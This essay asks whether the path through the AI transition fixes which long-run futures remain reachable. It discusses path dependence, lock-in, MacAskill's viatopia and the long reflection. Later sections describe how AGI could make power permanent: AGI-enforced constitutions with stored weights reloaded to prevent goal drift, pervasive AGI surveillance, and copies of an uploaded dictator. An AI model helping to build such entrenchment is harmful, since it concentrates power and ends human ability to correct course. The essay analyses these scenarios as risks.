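# Does the path through the AI transition decide which futures remain reachable?

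## What does it mean for a path to decide which futures stay reachable?

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from assisting people to doing most of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. Nobody knows how long it will take or how it will end. Many writers describe a good world after the transition, with little disease and enough wealth for everyone, but fewer explain how the present could turn into that world. If events during the transition determine which futures stay reachable, these descriptions leave out what decides whether we reach a good one, although it may still make sense to choose a goal before planning how to reach it.

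Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written one essay on each half of the problem. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) sketches the world "if everything goes right". He assumes, without arguing for it, that very capable AI comes reasonably soon, and describes the next five to ten years in medicine, mental health, poverty, government and work. He considers what might slow the benefits, such as the fixed speed at which cells grow in a laboratory, but not how the world avoids disaster in the meantime. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about what he calls "the rite of passage itself", and lists what could go wrong: AI systems with hostile goals, terrorists with expert help, a dictator or company that uses AI to seize power, mass unemployment, and the shock of very fast change. How a civilisation survives its adolescence may also settle what sort of adult it becomes, although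 the metaphor makes the passage sound like a test that it either survives or does not.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Amodei dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI" for a similar idea, a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI doing AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one faster than the last did. An *end state* is a lasting condition of society after the transition, regardless of the steps that led to it. An end state is *reachable* if some feasible series of steps from the present would produce it with more than negligible probability.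 For example, whether a world in which all countries share the gains from AI equally is reachable depends partly on what the countries that get AI first would do with their lead.

### How much a path can settle

Economists call a process *path dependent* when a later outcome depends on which of several possible earlier events happened. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The standard gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked with that width and kept it for the first modern railways. Later engineers mostly favoured a broader gauge, but new lines had to connect with old ones, and over half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's.

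Puffert also describes a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur that shows how small the decisive early events can be. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between techniques A and B. Some value A 2 points more than B, the others value B 2 points more than A, and each technique gains 1 point for every ten people who have already bought it. While the two techniques are close, people follow their tastes. Once A is more than twenty buyers ahead, even those who would have preferred B do better with A, so everybody buys A from then on. The order in which the first few dozen buyers happened to arrive determines which technique wins.

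History can matter in a process without deciding which futures stay reachable. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes processes in which this period's outcome depends on the past from processes in which the long-run distribution of outcomes does. His example is the American settlement of the West. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, and therefore on whether farmers, trappers or gold miners led the way. But Page thinks people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

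Someone can deny that the path through the AI transition matters and still accept that the next few decades will look very different depending on who builds AGI and how. The *denial* is the view that the long-run odds of each end state are the same whichever path is taken. The *weak claim* is that the transition shifts those odds. The *strong claim* is that the transition fixes the end state, so that once it is over, one end state or a narrow family of them has almost all the probability and the others are no longer reachable.

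It is easy to mistake the weak claim for the strong one. The philosopher William MacAskill is among the firmest defenders of the view that this century matters for the very long run. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (the spread between how well and how badly it could go) will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall has to do with things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would be an enormous effect for one century, but it would still leave two-thirds of the variance in place. He does not derive the figure from a model, so it is best read as his judgement.

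*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists four views on which the path would not decide which futures stay reachable. Humanity may be almost certain to go extinct within a million years, evolution may push all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection may eventually lead everyone to the same goal. On any of these views, the outcome is more or less fixed already. The fourth view is that the choices of intelligent beings will always be unpredictable a thousand years ahead, in which case nothing ever gets fixed. Against all four, the paper argues that AGI would make it feasible to stabilise society in many different forms for millions of years, so early events could determine which form it takes. This is a claim about feasibility, and the paper acknowledges that people might choose not to stabilise society, or might all drift towards similar ideas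 of what is good.

### Wash-out and lock-in

The most common objection to caring about the path is *wash-out*, the fading of an action's effects until the long-run outcome no longer depends on it. MacAskill says that answering it requires finding effects that meet three conditions. The effect must be contingent, meaning that it could easily not have occurred. It must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And it must change the value we now expect the far future to have. By Page's account, the westward movement of Americans was not contingent. The railway gauge is contingent and has lasted two centuries, but hardly anybody thinks it makes the future better or worse.

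Predictable value is the hardest demand to meet, because a change can be permanent without anyone being able to say whether it was for the better. MacAskill replies that most people who worry about the long run already make such judgements. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who counts an AI takeover as a long-term disaster is comparing the worth of two civilisations. He sees no strong reason why someone could make that comparison but not compare, say, a century ending in American hegemony with one ending in Chinese hegemony. This is a good argument for consistency, but a sceptic could also be consistent by giving up the confident view about AI takeover.

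*Lock-in* is a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. The idea comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Before lock-in, the feature's long-run form is notably uncertain; afterwards, a much smaller set of possibilities has more than trivial probability. In Arthur's model, lock-in occurs when one technique's lead passes twenty buyers. Human extinction is also a lock-in event. So is the departure of many independent groups to settle space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently impossible.

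Defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, as most people would at first, excludes some important cases. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has a version of this definition, with key aspects of civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". But suppose a ruler who commands every army on Earth could step down at any time, yet never does, and picks successors who never will. By this definition there is no lock-in, though MacAskill regards cases of this kind as among the central ones. Finnveden et al. add the case of beings whose makers designed them to dislike certain changes. It is hard to say whether these beings have the option of making those changes, and the answer should not matter much to somebody who wants to know how the future will go.

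Persistence makes a poor definition as well. Formation Research's *What is Lock-In?* defines lock-in as any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, and its examples include the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza. That is too broad, and it may also exclude a society stuck for ever in a cycle of boom and bust, where nothing in particular stays the same. A hegemon's form of government might change many times over the centuries while it still mattered which country had become the hegemon.

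The definition in terms of uncertainty also has drawbacks. It draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because it doesn't specify how far uncertainty must fall. The paper that proposes it also concedes that it counts as lock-in both a rash decision to impose today's best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

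### A society with two conditions

Wash-out and lock-in can come from the same process. Suppose a society has either good or bad government and switches between them with probability 0.1 each decade. Take two copies of this society, one that comes out of the transition with good government and one that comes out with bad.

After a decade, the chance of good government is 0.9 in the lucky copy and 0.1 in the unlucky one, a difference of 0.8. After two decades, the lucky copy has good government if it never switched or switched twice, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The unlucky copy's chance is 0.18, so the difference is 0.64, or 0.8 squared. Each further decade multiplies the difference by 0.8. If the probability of switching in a decade is *p*, the starting point makes a difference of (1 − 2*p*) to the power *n* after *n* decades.

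| Time since the transition | Difference if *p* = 0.1 | Difference if *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 decades | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 30 decades | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| 100 decades | almost nothing | 0.82 |
| 1,000 decades | almost nothing | 0.14 |

If *p*, the probability of switching in each decade, is 0.1, the effect of the transition eventually fades. Three centuries later, both copies have good government about half the time, even though the government in each decade depended heavily on the one before. This again illustrates Page's distinction. If some technology cuts the switching probability to 0.001, someone who knew only how the transition ended could correctly guess the government a thousand years later about nine times in ten. This is lock-in, even though the society can still change in any decade. The copy that came out of the transition with bad government has about a 1% chance of good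 government after a century and 9% after a millennium, so whether good government is still reachable for it depends on how small a probability counts as negligible.

How much of the difference remains also depends on the length of time. After a million years, almost nothing would remain even at a switching probability of 0.001 per decade. Keeping half of it for that long would require a probability of about 0.0000035 per decade. Christian Tarsney studied this problem in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), longtermism being the view that what we should do depends mainly on effects in the far future. According to Thornley's summary, his model has a constant yearly probability of a nullifying event, after which the state of the world no longer depends on what anyone did at the start. The two-state society has the same structure, because a switching probability of 0.1 is equivalent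 to a one-in-five chance each decade that a coin toss picks the next government.

Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on pandemic prevention, to avert an existential catastrophe, with spending it on public health in poor countries. If civilisation spreads to other stars, pandemic prevention does more expected good as long as nullifying events have a probability below about 0.000135 a year. If civilisation stays on Earth, the threshold is about 0.000000012. The society with *p* at 0.001 has a rate of roughly 0.0002 a year, which is above both thresholds. But Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, and when he relaxes two of them, the threshold for an Earth-bound civilisation rises to about 0.006, well above that society's rate. His thresholds concern whether a civilisation exists at all, and they would differ for the quality of its government. But there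 too, what counts as "persistent enough" can change by a factor of several hundred thousand depending on one's guesses about how much value is at stake.

The date of the fall in *p* matters as much as its size. If the probability drops to 0.001 three decades after the transition, about half of the original difference is still there to preserve. If it drops after thirty decades, the society locks in whichever government it has by then, which the transition barely influenced. The cause of the fall matters too, because a technology can make one kind of change less likely than the other. If bad government gives way to good with probability 0.1 a decade and good to bad with probability 0.001, then within about five centuries each copy has good government 99 times in 100. If the numbers are reversed, as they might be by a technology that served entrenched rulers, each copy ends up with bad government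 just as often. In both cases the starting point no longer matters, so the denial is true.

So the dispute over the path is largely about whether, when and how the switching rate falls. MacAskill grants that societies have been in constant flux, but he compares this to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball still settles in one slot. The analogy shows that past instability does not rule out later stability, but it gives no reason to expect stability. For that he relies on particular causes, such as institutions in which AGI enforces the rules. He thinks these causes could come soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three.

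In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, the writer Holden Karnofsky breaks the switching rate into its causes by asking why emperors who wanted to keep things the same forever could not. He answers that they died, new generations replaced the old, no government could watch everything, droughts and other natural events intervened, and many governments wanted improvement more than permanence. Advanced technology could weaken all of these causes. He is much less sure about competition, since a government with perfect control at home could still face attack from abroad. Competition might fade if one power gets far enough ahead, if the great powers divide up territory and keep to the bargain, or if settlements in space turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. It might also persist but lead somewhere predictable, with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings in charge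 of most of the galaxy. He calls this one of the less developed parts of his thinking and says he is far from confident in it.

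## Can a good end state be described without the route to it?

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether to work out what a perfectly just society would be like before asking how to improve the present one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the study of a perfectly just society *ideal theory*. It assumes that almost everyone follows the rules and that poverty or chaos does not put justice out of reach. *Nonideal theory* deals with the injustice that actually exists. Rawls thought ideal theory should come first because nonideal theory has no goal without it.

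In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), John Simmons defends working out the goal before the route. On his view, a policy that reduces injustice today may still be a mistake if it makes full justice harder to achieve later, and without a target nobody can tell such a policy from real progress. For example, some people worry that if a rich country opened its borders first, voters would stop supporting a generous welfare state, even though a country with both would be better than a country with either alone. Someone who believed this would need to think about the final combination before choosing the first reform.

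Philosophers often picture the problem as a mountain range in which each place is a possible society. Neighboring places have similar institutions, and higher places are better societies. Suppose the present is at a height of 40. A nearby peak to the east has a height of 60. The best feasible society, at 95, is far to the west, across a valley at 25. People who only take steps that lead upwards will arrive at 60 and stay there, since every step from there leads down. They will also be farther from the best society, and reaching it would now mean going down 35 points instead of 15, which voters or rulers may never accept. So a series of real improvements can put the best end state out of reach, and people who judge each step only by whether it leads upwards would not notice. This is the best argument for describing the destination first.

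### Arguments for starting from the present

Karl Popper argued against planning society around a fixed end state in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasts the utopian engineer, who decides on an ultimate aim and a blueprint for the whole society before acting, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the most urgent evils and fights them one at a time. If a scheme for unemployment insurance goes wrong, the damage is limited and the government can adjust it. If a government rebuilds everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which failure. Popper also thought that such a project would need a few people with great power, and would take so long that their successors might no longer share the ideal, making the sacrifices pointless. The mathematician John von Neumann, writing about the dangers of technology in 1955, similarly put his faith in many small correct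 decisions.

Popper's case for piecemeal reform depends on people being able to correct small mistakes, and it is disputed whether they will be able to during the AI transition. If some early choices turn out to be permanent, a reformer who fixes one problem at a time could make such a choice without realising. But permanence is also a reason to fear blueprints more, because nobody could correct a mistaken one either.

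In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen argues that we can compare two societies without any picture of a perfect one, just as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. People could see, without a theory of perfect justice, that abolishing slavery would make the world more just. Sen adds that such a theory wouldn't be enough to rank imperfect societies. In his example, a person who prefers red wine to white might well prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red. A society that copies half of the ideal can likewise be worse than one that copies none of it.

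Sen is right that we can compare heights without knowing the highest one, but Simmons is talking about routes. We can know that 60 is higher than 40 without knowing that the way to 95 leads in the other direction. An essay about ideal theory from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, warns that always going up could leave us stranded on a "local optimum", a peak higher than everything near it but lower than others further away.

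The philosopher Gerald Gaus accepts this picture in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), but mostly sides with Sen anyway. What he calls The Choice is between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal (quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017). We know how societies like ours work because we have lived in them. The more a society differs from ours, the less we know about how its institutions would work together, and the ideal is likely to be very different. In *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Holbo (2016) sums up the advice as climbing the mountain you are on instead of looking for the highest, which you probably can't see from where you are.

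Suppose that a society that sets out for the ideal either arrives at 95 or gets stuck in the valley at 25. If the probability of arriving is *q*, the expected height is 25 + 70*q*, which is better than a certain 60 only if *q* is above 50%. If there is a 50% chance that the distant peak is only 45 high, the average height on arrival falls to 70, and *q* has to be above about 78%. But if the peak is certain to be 95 high and a society that fails can return to its starting height of 40, *q* only needs to be above about 36%. So the case for setting out depends as much on whether people can turn back as on how good the destination is.

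Gaus (2018), replying to critics of his book, gives an example of how valleys can arise. A society can run each of four areas of life (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) through a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D), which makes 81 possible societies. With ten areas there would be 59,049. Suppose we live in BMMM, where a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets do everything else, and our society scores 50. Our ideal is DMDD, which leaves only private goods to the market and scores 100. Letting people vote on public goods would give us DMMM, which is closer to the ideal. But if incomes are still very unequal, the rich may control the vote, and the score falls to 40. Letting officials decide incomes instead would give us BMBM, which moves away from the ideal of self-government but may raise the score to 60.

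The valley exists because the areas interact, so a reform that works well in one combination works badly in another. Gaus takes the mathematics from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who studied how an organism's fitness depends on *N* genes when each interacts with *K* others. If *K* is zero, each gene can be improved separately and there is only one peak. As *K* grows, more local peaks appear. At the maximum, when every gene interacts with all the others, changing a single gene can move fitness anywhere in the range. Gaus thinks that a society with many interacting institutions is almost certain to face The Choice. He also expects that we would drastically revise our opinion of DMDD if we ever got partway there.

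But whether there is a valley also depends on how we arrange the possible societies. Gaus admits that someone could see BMBM as a step towards DMDD, in which case improvement and progress would go in the same direction. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, objects that pictures of mountains have come to dominate the debate. As Gaus describes Wiens's alternative, we would rank the societies that meet certain constraints, without any distances between them and so without any valleys. Gaus replies that reformers always start somewhere and have to build from there. He compares them to a manufacturer that puts most of its research teams on small improvements to an existing product, but has a few work on radical ideas whose chances nobody can estimate. This seems sensible, and it means that Gaus's argument allows for having an ideal but not for betting everything on it.

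His argument is also weaker for the AI transition than for ordinary politics, because it depends on people knowing the results of nearby reforms much better than those of distant ones. During an intelligence explosion, every option, including carrying on as before, might lead within a few years to a society that nobody has experienced. The peak at 60 would then be nearly as uncertain as the one at 95. Nearby reforms would be less safe, but the ideal would be no easier to know.

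Gaus proposes an open society in which groups with different ideas of justice search for improvements and learn from each other, even if some refuse to talk. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may think each other mad, but the evangelical might listen to a Catholic scientist, who listens to a broad-minded secular scientist, who listens to the atheist. Gaus thinks that any single view of justice is likely to get stuck on a poor local peak, and that people who see the problem differently can sometimes point out a way off it.

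### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill also wants something to aim at, but not an ideal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he complains that almost nobody has described what should come after superintelligence. Amodei and other company leaders list benefits such as cures for diseases, but MacAskill thinks these lists fall far short of a vision for a society that AGI would transform completely. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom asks how life could have meaning once nobody needs to work, a question that arises only after the transition has gone well.

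MacAskill coined the word *viatopia* for an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, teenagers who don't know what they want to do with their lives can still know that a good education will keep their options open. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means aiming for a chosen end state, and with *protopianism*, Kevin Kelly's word for solving the most urgent problems one by one, much as Popper recommended. MacAskill rejects utopianism because past utopias usually look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. He thinks protopianism isn't enough because the transition will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to decide which matter most.

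MacAskill describes what a waystation should have by adapting Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. *Societal primary goods* are useful to a society whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. But abundance and good coordination would be just as useful to a society with terrible aims, so he adds conditions that help a society choose well: many futures should remain possible, people should have the ability and the desire to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. The arrangements that make this possible should also be hard to overturn.

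In the mountain analogy, a viatopian and a protopian would sometimes disagree about where to go. Suppose people can climb to a point at height 60 or go to a plateau at 50. From the plateau, they have a 60% chance of finding a way to 95, and otherwise they stay at 50. The plateau's expected height is therefore 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77. A protopian would climb to 60 because it is higher than 50, but a viatopian would go to the plateau. MacAskill's example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security. The argument for the plateau is only as reliable as the 60% guess.

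In the notes to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the same essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of being guaranteed a *best feasible outcome*. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If extinction has zero value, a society with an even chance of extinction and of a best feasible outcome would count as a viatopia. That seems odd for a place to stop and think, and it conflicts with the very low risk of catastrophe on his own list. The peak at 60 would also count, since 60 is more than half of 95, even though it is a dead end. MacAskill could answer that ordinary good futures are worth far less than half of the best ones, and he does say there is little reason to expect markets and geopolitics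 to lead by default to anything close to the best. For people who think value can't be measured on such a scale, he suggests a different definition, a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which would exclude the society with an even chance of extinction.

The definition also brings back some of the problem that the waystation was meant to avoid. To know whether a society has half the value of the best feasible outcome, we need some idea of how good that outcome is. The list of goods is easier to use because it only requires guesses about what helps people choose well. It is probably the more useful part of the proposal, although the case for it is weaker if every sensible reformer already wants the things on it.

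### Who would build the waystation?

One reader of MacAskill's essay objected to the word "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, so the hope that they will reach a useful agreement is itself utopian. Markets might avoid this problem, because buyers and sellers don't need to agree about what a good society is. A government could prevent anyone from monopolising superintelligence, tax companies for the harm they do to others, redistribute income, and otherwise let people's choices about what to buy and sell shape the future. Like MacAskill's waystation, this approach doesn't specify a destination.

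Economic theory only partly supports relying on markets to reach a good future. The first welfare theorem shows that, without market failures such as monopoly or pollution, competitive markets reach a result in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. But a world in which one person owns almost everything and eight billion people are miserable can meet that condition. Under the second welfare theorem, markets can reach any efficient result, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. This requires somebody with the power and the will to do it, which may be the hardest part in a world with superintelligence. Markets also respond only to those who can pay, so they would give little weight to future generations or to AI systems that might have interests of their own. Markets are therefore plausible as only one part of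 a waystation.

Robert Nozick's *meta-utopia*, which MacAskill mentions as another possible viatopia, is also meant to make agreement unnecessary. Many communities pursue their own visions, anyone can leave, and no community can impose its vision on the others. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) considers how such a world could go wrong. If the barriers between communities are too weak, one expansionist culture may take over all the others. If each community uses AI to block outside ideas and prevent people from leaving, the result is many small lock-ins, some of them awful. Even if every community were pleasant, people might be unable to move, or variety might continue forever without anyone learning which ways of living are better.

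### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for a waystation is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have both promoted. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value (quoted in MichaelA 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). It would come after humanity had reduced the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level, but before it took any major irreversible step, such as spreading to the stars. Proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

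The economist Robin Hanson strongly disagrees in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is common and hard to postpone, because many small local choices tend to go in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Stopping this for centuries would take much stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, enough to count as a world government. People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, any small group could veto it, and the reflection might last forever.

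This is a strong objection to the version that lasts thousands of years, but MacAskill now says the waystation may not need to last long. With enough AI to help, people might finish the necessary thinking quickly, and he considers it unwise to assume otherwise. A short reflection gives people less time to get used to it, but it still requires coordination, because somebody has to make sure everyone keeps to the pause.

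The pseudonymous writer steven0461 doubts that a period of reflection would still be needed by the time it was possible. A system would have to prevent events that damage humanity's thinking about its values, such as disasters, without preventing those that improve it. steven0461 argues that any intelligence able to tell them apart would already understand human values well enough to calculate most of the answer without the reflection. That seems too quick, because we can often recognise a bad influence on a debate, such as a threat of violence, without knowing how the debate would end. Someone might also think that the answer matters partly because people reached it themselves, and MacAskill allows for this by judging whole histories rather than final states.

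A more practical difficulty is that safety can conflict with keeping options open. For instance, surveillance of everyone on Earth might prevent a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus, but it would also make it easier for a government to stay in power forever. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that because such trade-offs are everywhere, it may not make sense to treat safety and reflection as two separate stages. If so, a society can't put off thinking about what it wants until it is safe, because its choice of how to become safe will already depend on some of its values.

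### Getting there in small steps

A waystation also needs a route to it. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes beginning with very small steps. For example, the country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced work for a month, and by the end of the month its leaders might see that they need another, and then several more. Or the country might invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and the convention might decide on a temporary one that expires after a year. A one-month pause is easier to agree to than one of several decades, and the people who decide whether to extend it will know more by then, partly because they will have better AI advisers.

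He points out that power can grow in the same way. Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40, for a total of 70 years. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. A ruler could therefore pass the point of no return long before anyone had the technology to stay in power forever.

The similarity between the two processes is also a problem for his proposal. In a comment on the essay, Jacob Watts observes that the rulers in the second example want to keep power throughout, so it is easy to see why each period leads to a longer one. It is less clear why people who have paused for a month should want to pause for longer. Watts also thinks the constitution example looks like a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. Another commenter, OscarD, worries that people who want faster progress will oppose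 a one-month pause because they will see it as the start of a very long one.

Much may depend on what happens when people can't agree. If the pause continues until people vote to end it, a small group can keep it going, as Hanson fears. If it ends unless people vote to extend it, a small group can stop the reflection before it has achieved anything. A company or country that expects to win the race would have a strong reason to do so.

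## How could choices made around the arrival of AGI become permanent?

Most attempts to lock in a particular future have failed. Hitler's promised Thousand-Year Reich fell after twelve years. Some of the biggest changes in human life, such as the move from hunting and gathering to farming, happened without anybody choosing them. Someone who expects such changes to continue will conclude that the effects of choices made around the arrival of AGI will fade too. MacAskill's roulette wheel analogy shows that this kind of change can end, but a sceptic can fairly ask what would slow it down.

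In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask, much as Karnofsky does, why past governments lost control. Besides the deaths of leaders, they point to foreign invasion, which ended the Aztec empire; new technologies that favoured new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism spread; and rebellion by soldiers or citizens. Each of these causes could stop mattering, because medicine might end ageing, a single power or alliance might govern the world, society might run out of major things to invent, and machines might replace the soldiers whose loyalty every ruler now needs.

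Ending just one of these causes of change might not make much difference. The three cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because something else would soon remove him. So the argument works only if several causes disappear at roughly the same time. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects this because he thinks AGI would set off explosive technological progress, which would bring the relevant inventions within years or decades.

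### A constitution that an AGI enforces

MacAskill, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, describes how a country, company or alliance that dominates the world after AGI could keep a constitution in force forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then give the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution, consult the AGI when the text is unclear, and stop anyone from building robots that don't. The dominant power would also store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places. As the AGIs in charge learned and changed over the years, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution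 means.

An AGI could preserve intentions much better than a text can. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about technologies that didn't exist in their time. But an AGI could spend years discussing hypothetical cases with the people who wrote a constitution, then answer questions about real cases centuries later.

The copying is the best-understood part. Computers occasionally turn a 1 into a 0 by accident, but a system with several copies can compare them and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next comparison, and that the errors are independent. With five copies, the majority is wrong only if at least three fail together, a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Using eleven copies reduces the chance to less than 1 in two billion. The copies have to be far apart for the errors to be independent, because a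 meteorite could destroy every copy in one building.

Enforcement could be expensive but is probably possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the extreme case of one loyal AGI watching each person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year. They report that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If it became ten times cheaper each decade, the same surveillance would cost under $900 per person per year after two decades. They think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

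Reloading the stored original is the cleverest part, and also the hardest. Suppose the constitution forbids weapons of mass destruction, and three hundred years later someone invents a machine that the constitution's drafters never imagined. The AGIs running the government have been learning all that time, and their idea of a weapon may have shifted. The stored original can't have drifted, but it knows nothing about the machine. The proposal is to start many fresh copies of the original, explain the machine to each in a different way, and let them discuss whether the constitution forbids it. If their verdicts depend on the order in which they heard the facts, something other than the constitution is influencing them.

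A constitution of this kind could also protect a democracy, so that nobody could overthrow the government but the population could still change it by voting. Two rival countries could also make a permanent treaty, if each could verify that the other's police and military machines would obey it. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle once people can read an AGI's goals from its weights. He expects that both sides would want to enforce some treaties this way, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid economic conflict or war.

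In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that no institution has ever had the uncontested military and economic dominance that the argument assumes. They also find it unclear why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create such an institution, since elections and the separation of powers exist partly to assure everyone that nobody will ever have that kind of power. They add that people with different values can already make deals through contracts and laws, which can be as strong or as temporary as they like.

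This is a good objection to the claim that such an institution is likely, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly claim that it would work if a large majority of the world's powers set it up. A single country could also use the same method at home, and its constitution would last as long as the country kept a stable share of world power. And if a small group can seize dominance, it doesn't need everyone's consent.

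### Other ways for early choices to last

A ruler who never died might not need a constitution to make his rule permanent. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to closely imitate his personality, and then filling the Soviet leadership, police and army with copies of himself. Without foreign interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

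Values could also outlive the people who hold them. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator might then not need secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of him. Values could also become fixed in a free society. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents could end it by making sure that their children share their morals.

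People might also make their own beliefs and loyalties permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Others in their communities might then feel pressure to do the same. This would matter most for the long run if these people also held power for a very long time.

*Technological maturity* is the hypothetical point at which society has discovered essentially everything it can. After that, no invention could upset the existing order. But new technology might stop threatening those in power long before then. If one coalition is far ahead and can make as many loyal AGIs as it wants, an invention is unlikely to help a weak group enough to overpower that coalition.

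The last mechanism can work without a single dominant power. International relations scholars call a situation *defence-dominant* when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill thinks that with mature technology the advantage could be permanent, especially between star systems. If so, whoever first settles a star system can keep it indefinitely, and how people first divide up the stars could shape everything that happens there afterwards. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a more principled scheme might be based on the wrong principles.

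Space settlement might also begin sooner than it seems. MacAskill estimates that the sun's energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the first owners of a resource often don't keep it, because trade moves resources to whoever can use them best. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse worry that there may be little to trade. If two civilisations both want as many stars as possible, value each additional star equally, and don't mind waiting, then any exchange of stars that helps one hurts the other.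 Goldstein and Salib answer that this treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and the other in turning matter into computers. Both would gain by reaching stars sooner, because the expansion of the universe puts more of them out of reach every year.

Trade could make two civilisations richer without the smaller one catching up. If one starts with 90% of the stars and the other with 10%, specialisation might double the value of every star without changing their shares. The US government broke up Standard Oil, but nobody could do that to the owner of a well-defended galaxy unless the first settlers had agreed on a government for all of them. MacAskill allows for some trade but still thinks the final allocation would depend heavily on the first.

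### Engineering claims and guesses about motives

Each of these routes to permanence requires that something be technically possible and, in nearly every case, that somebody want to do it.

| Route | Engineering claim | Guess about motives |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced constitution | An AGI can keep a complex goal for ages and enforce it | Whoever has the power wants to bind the future |
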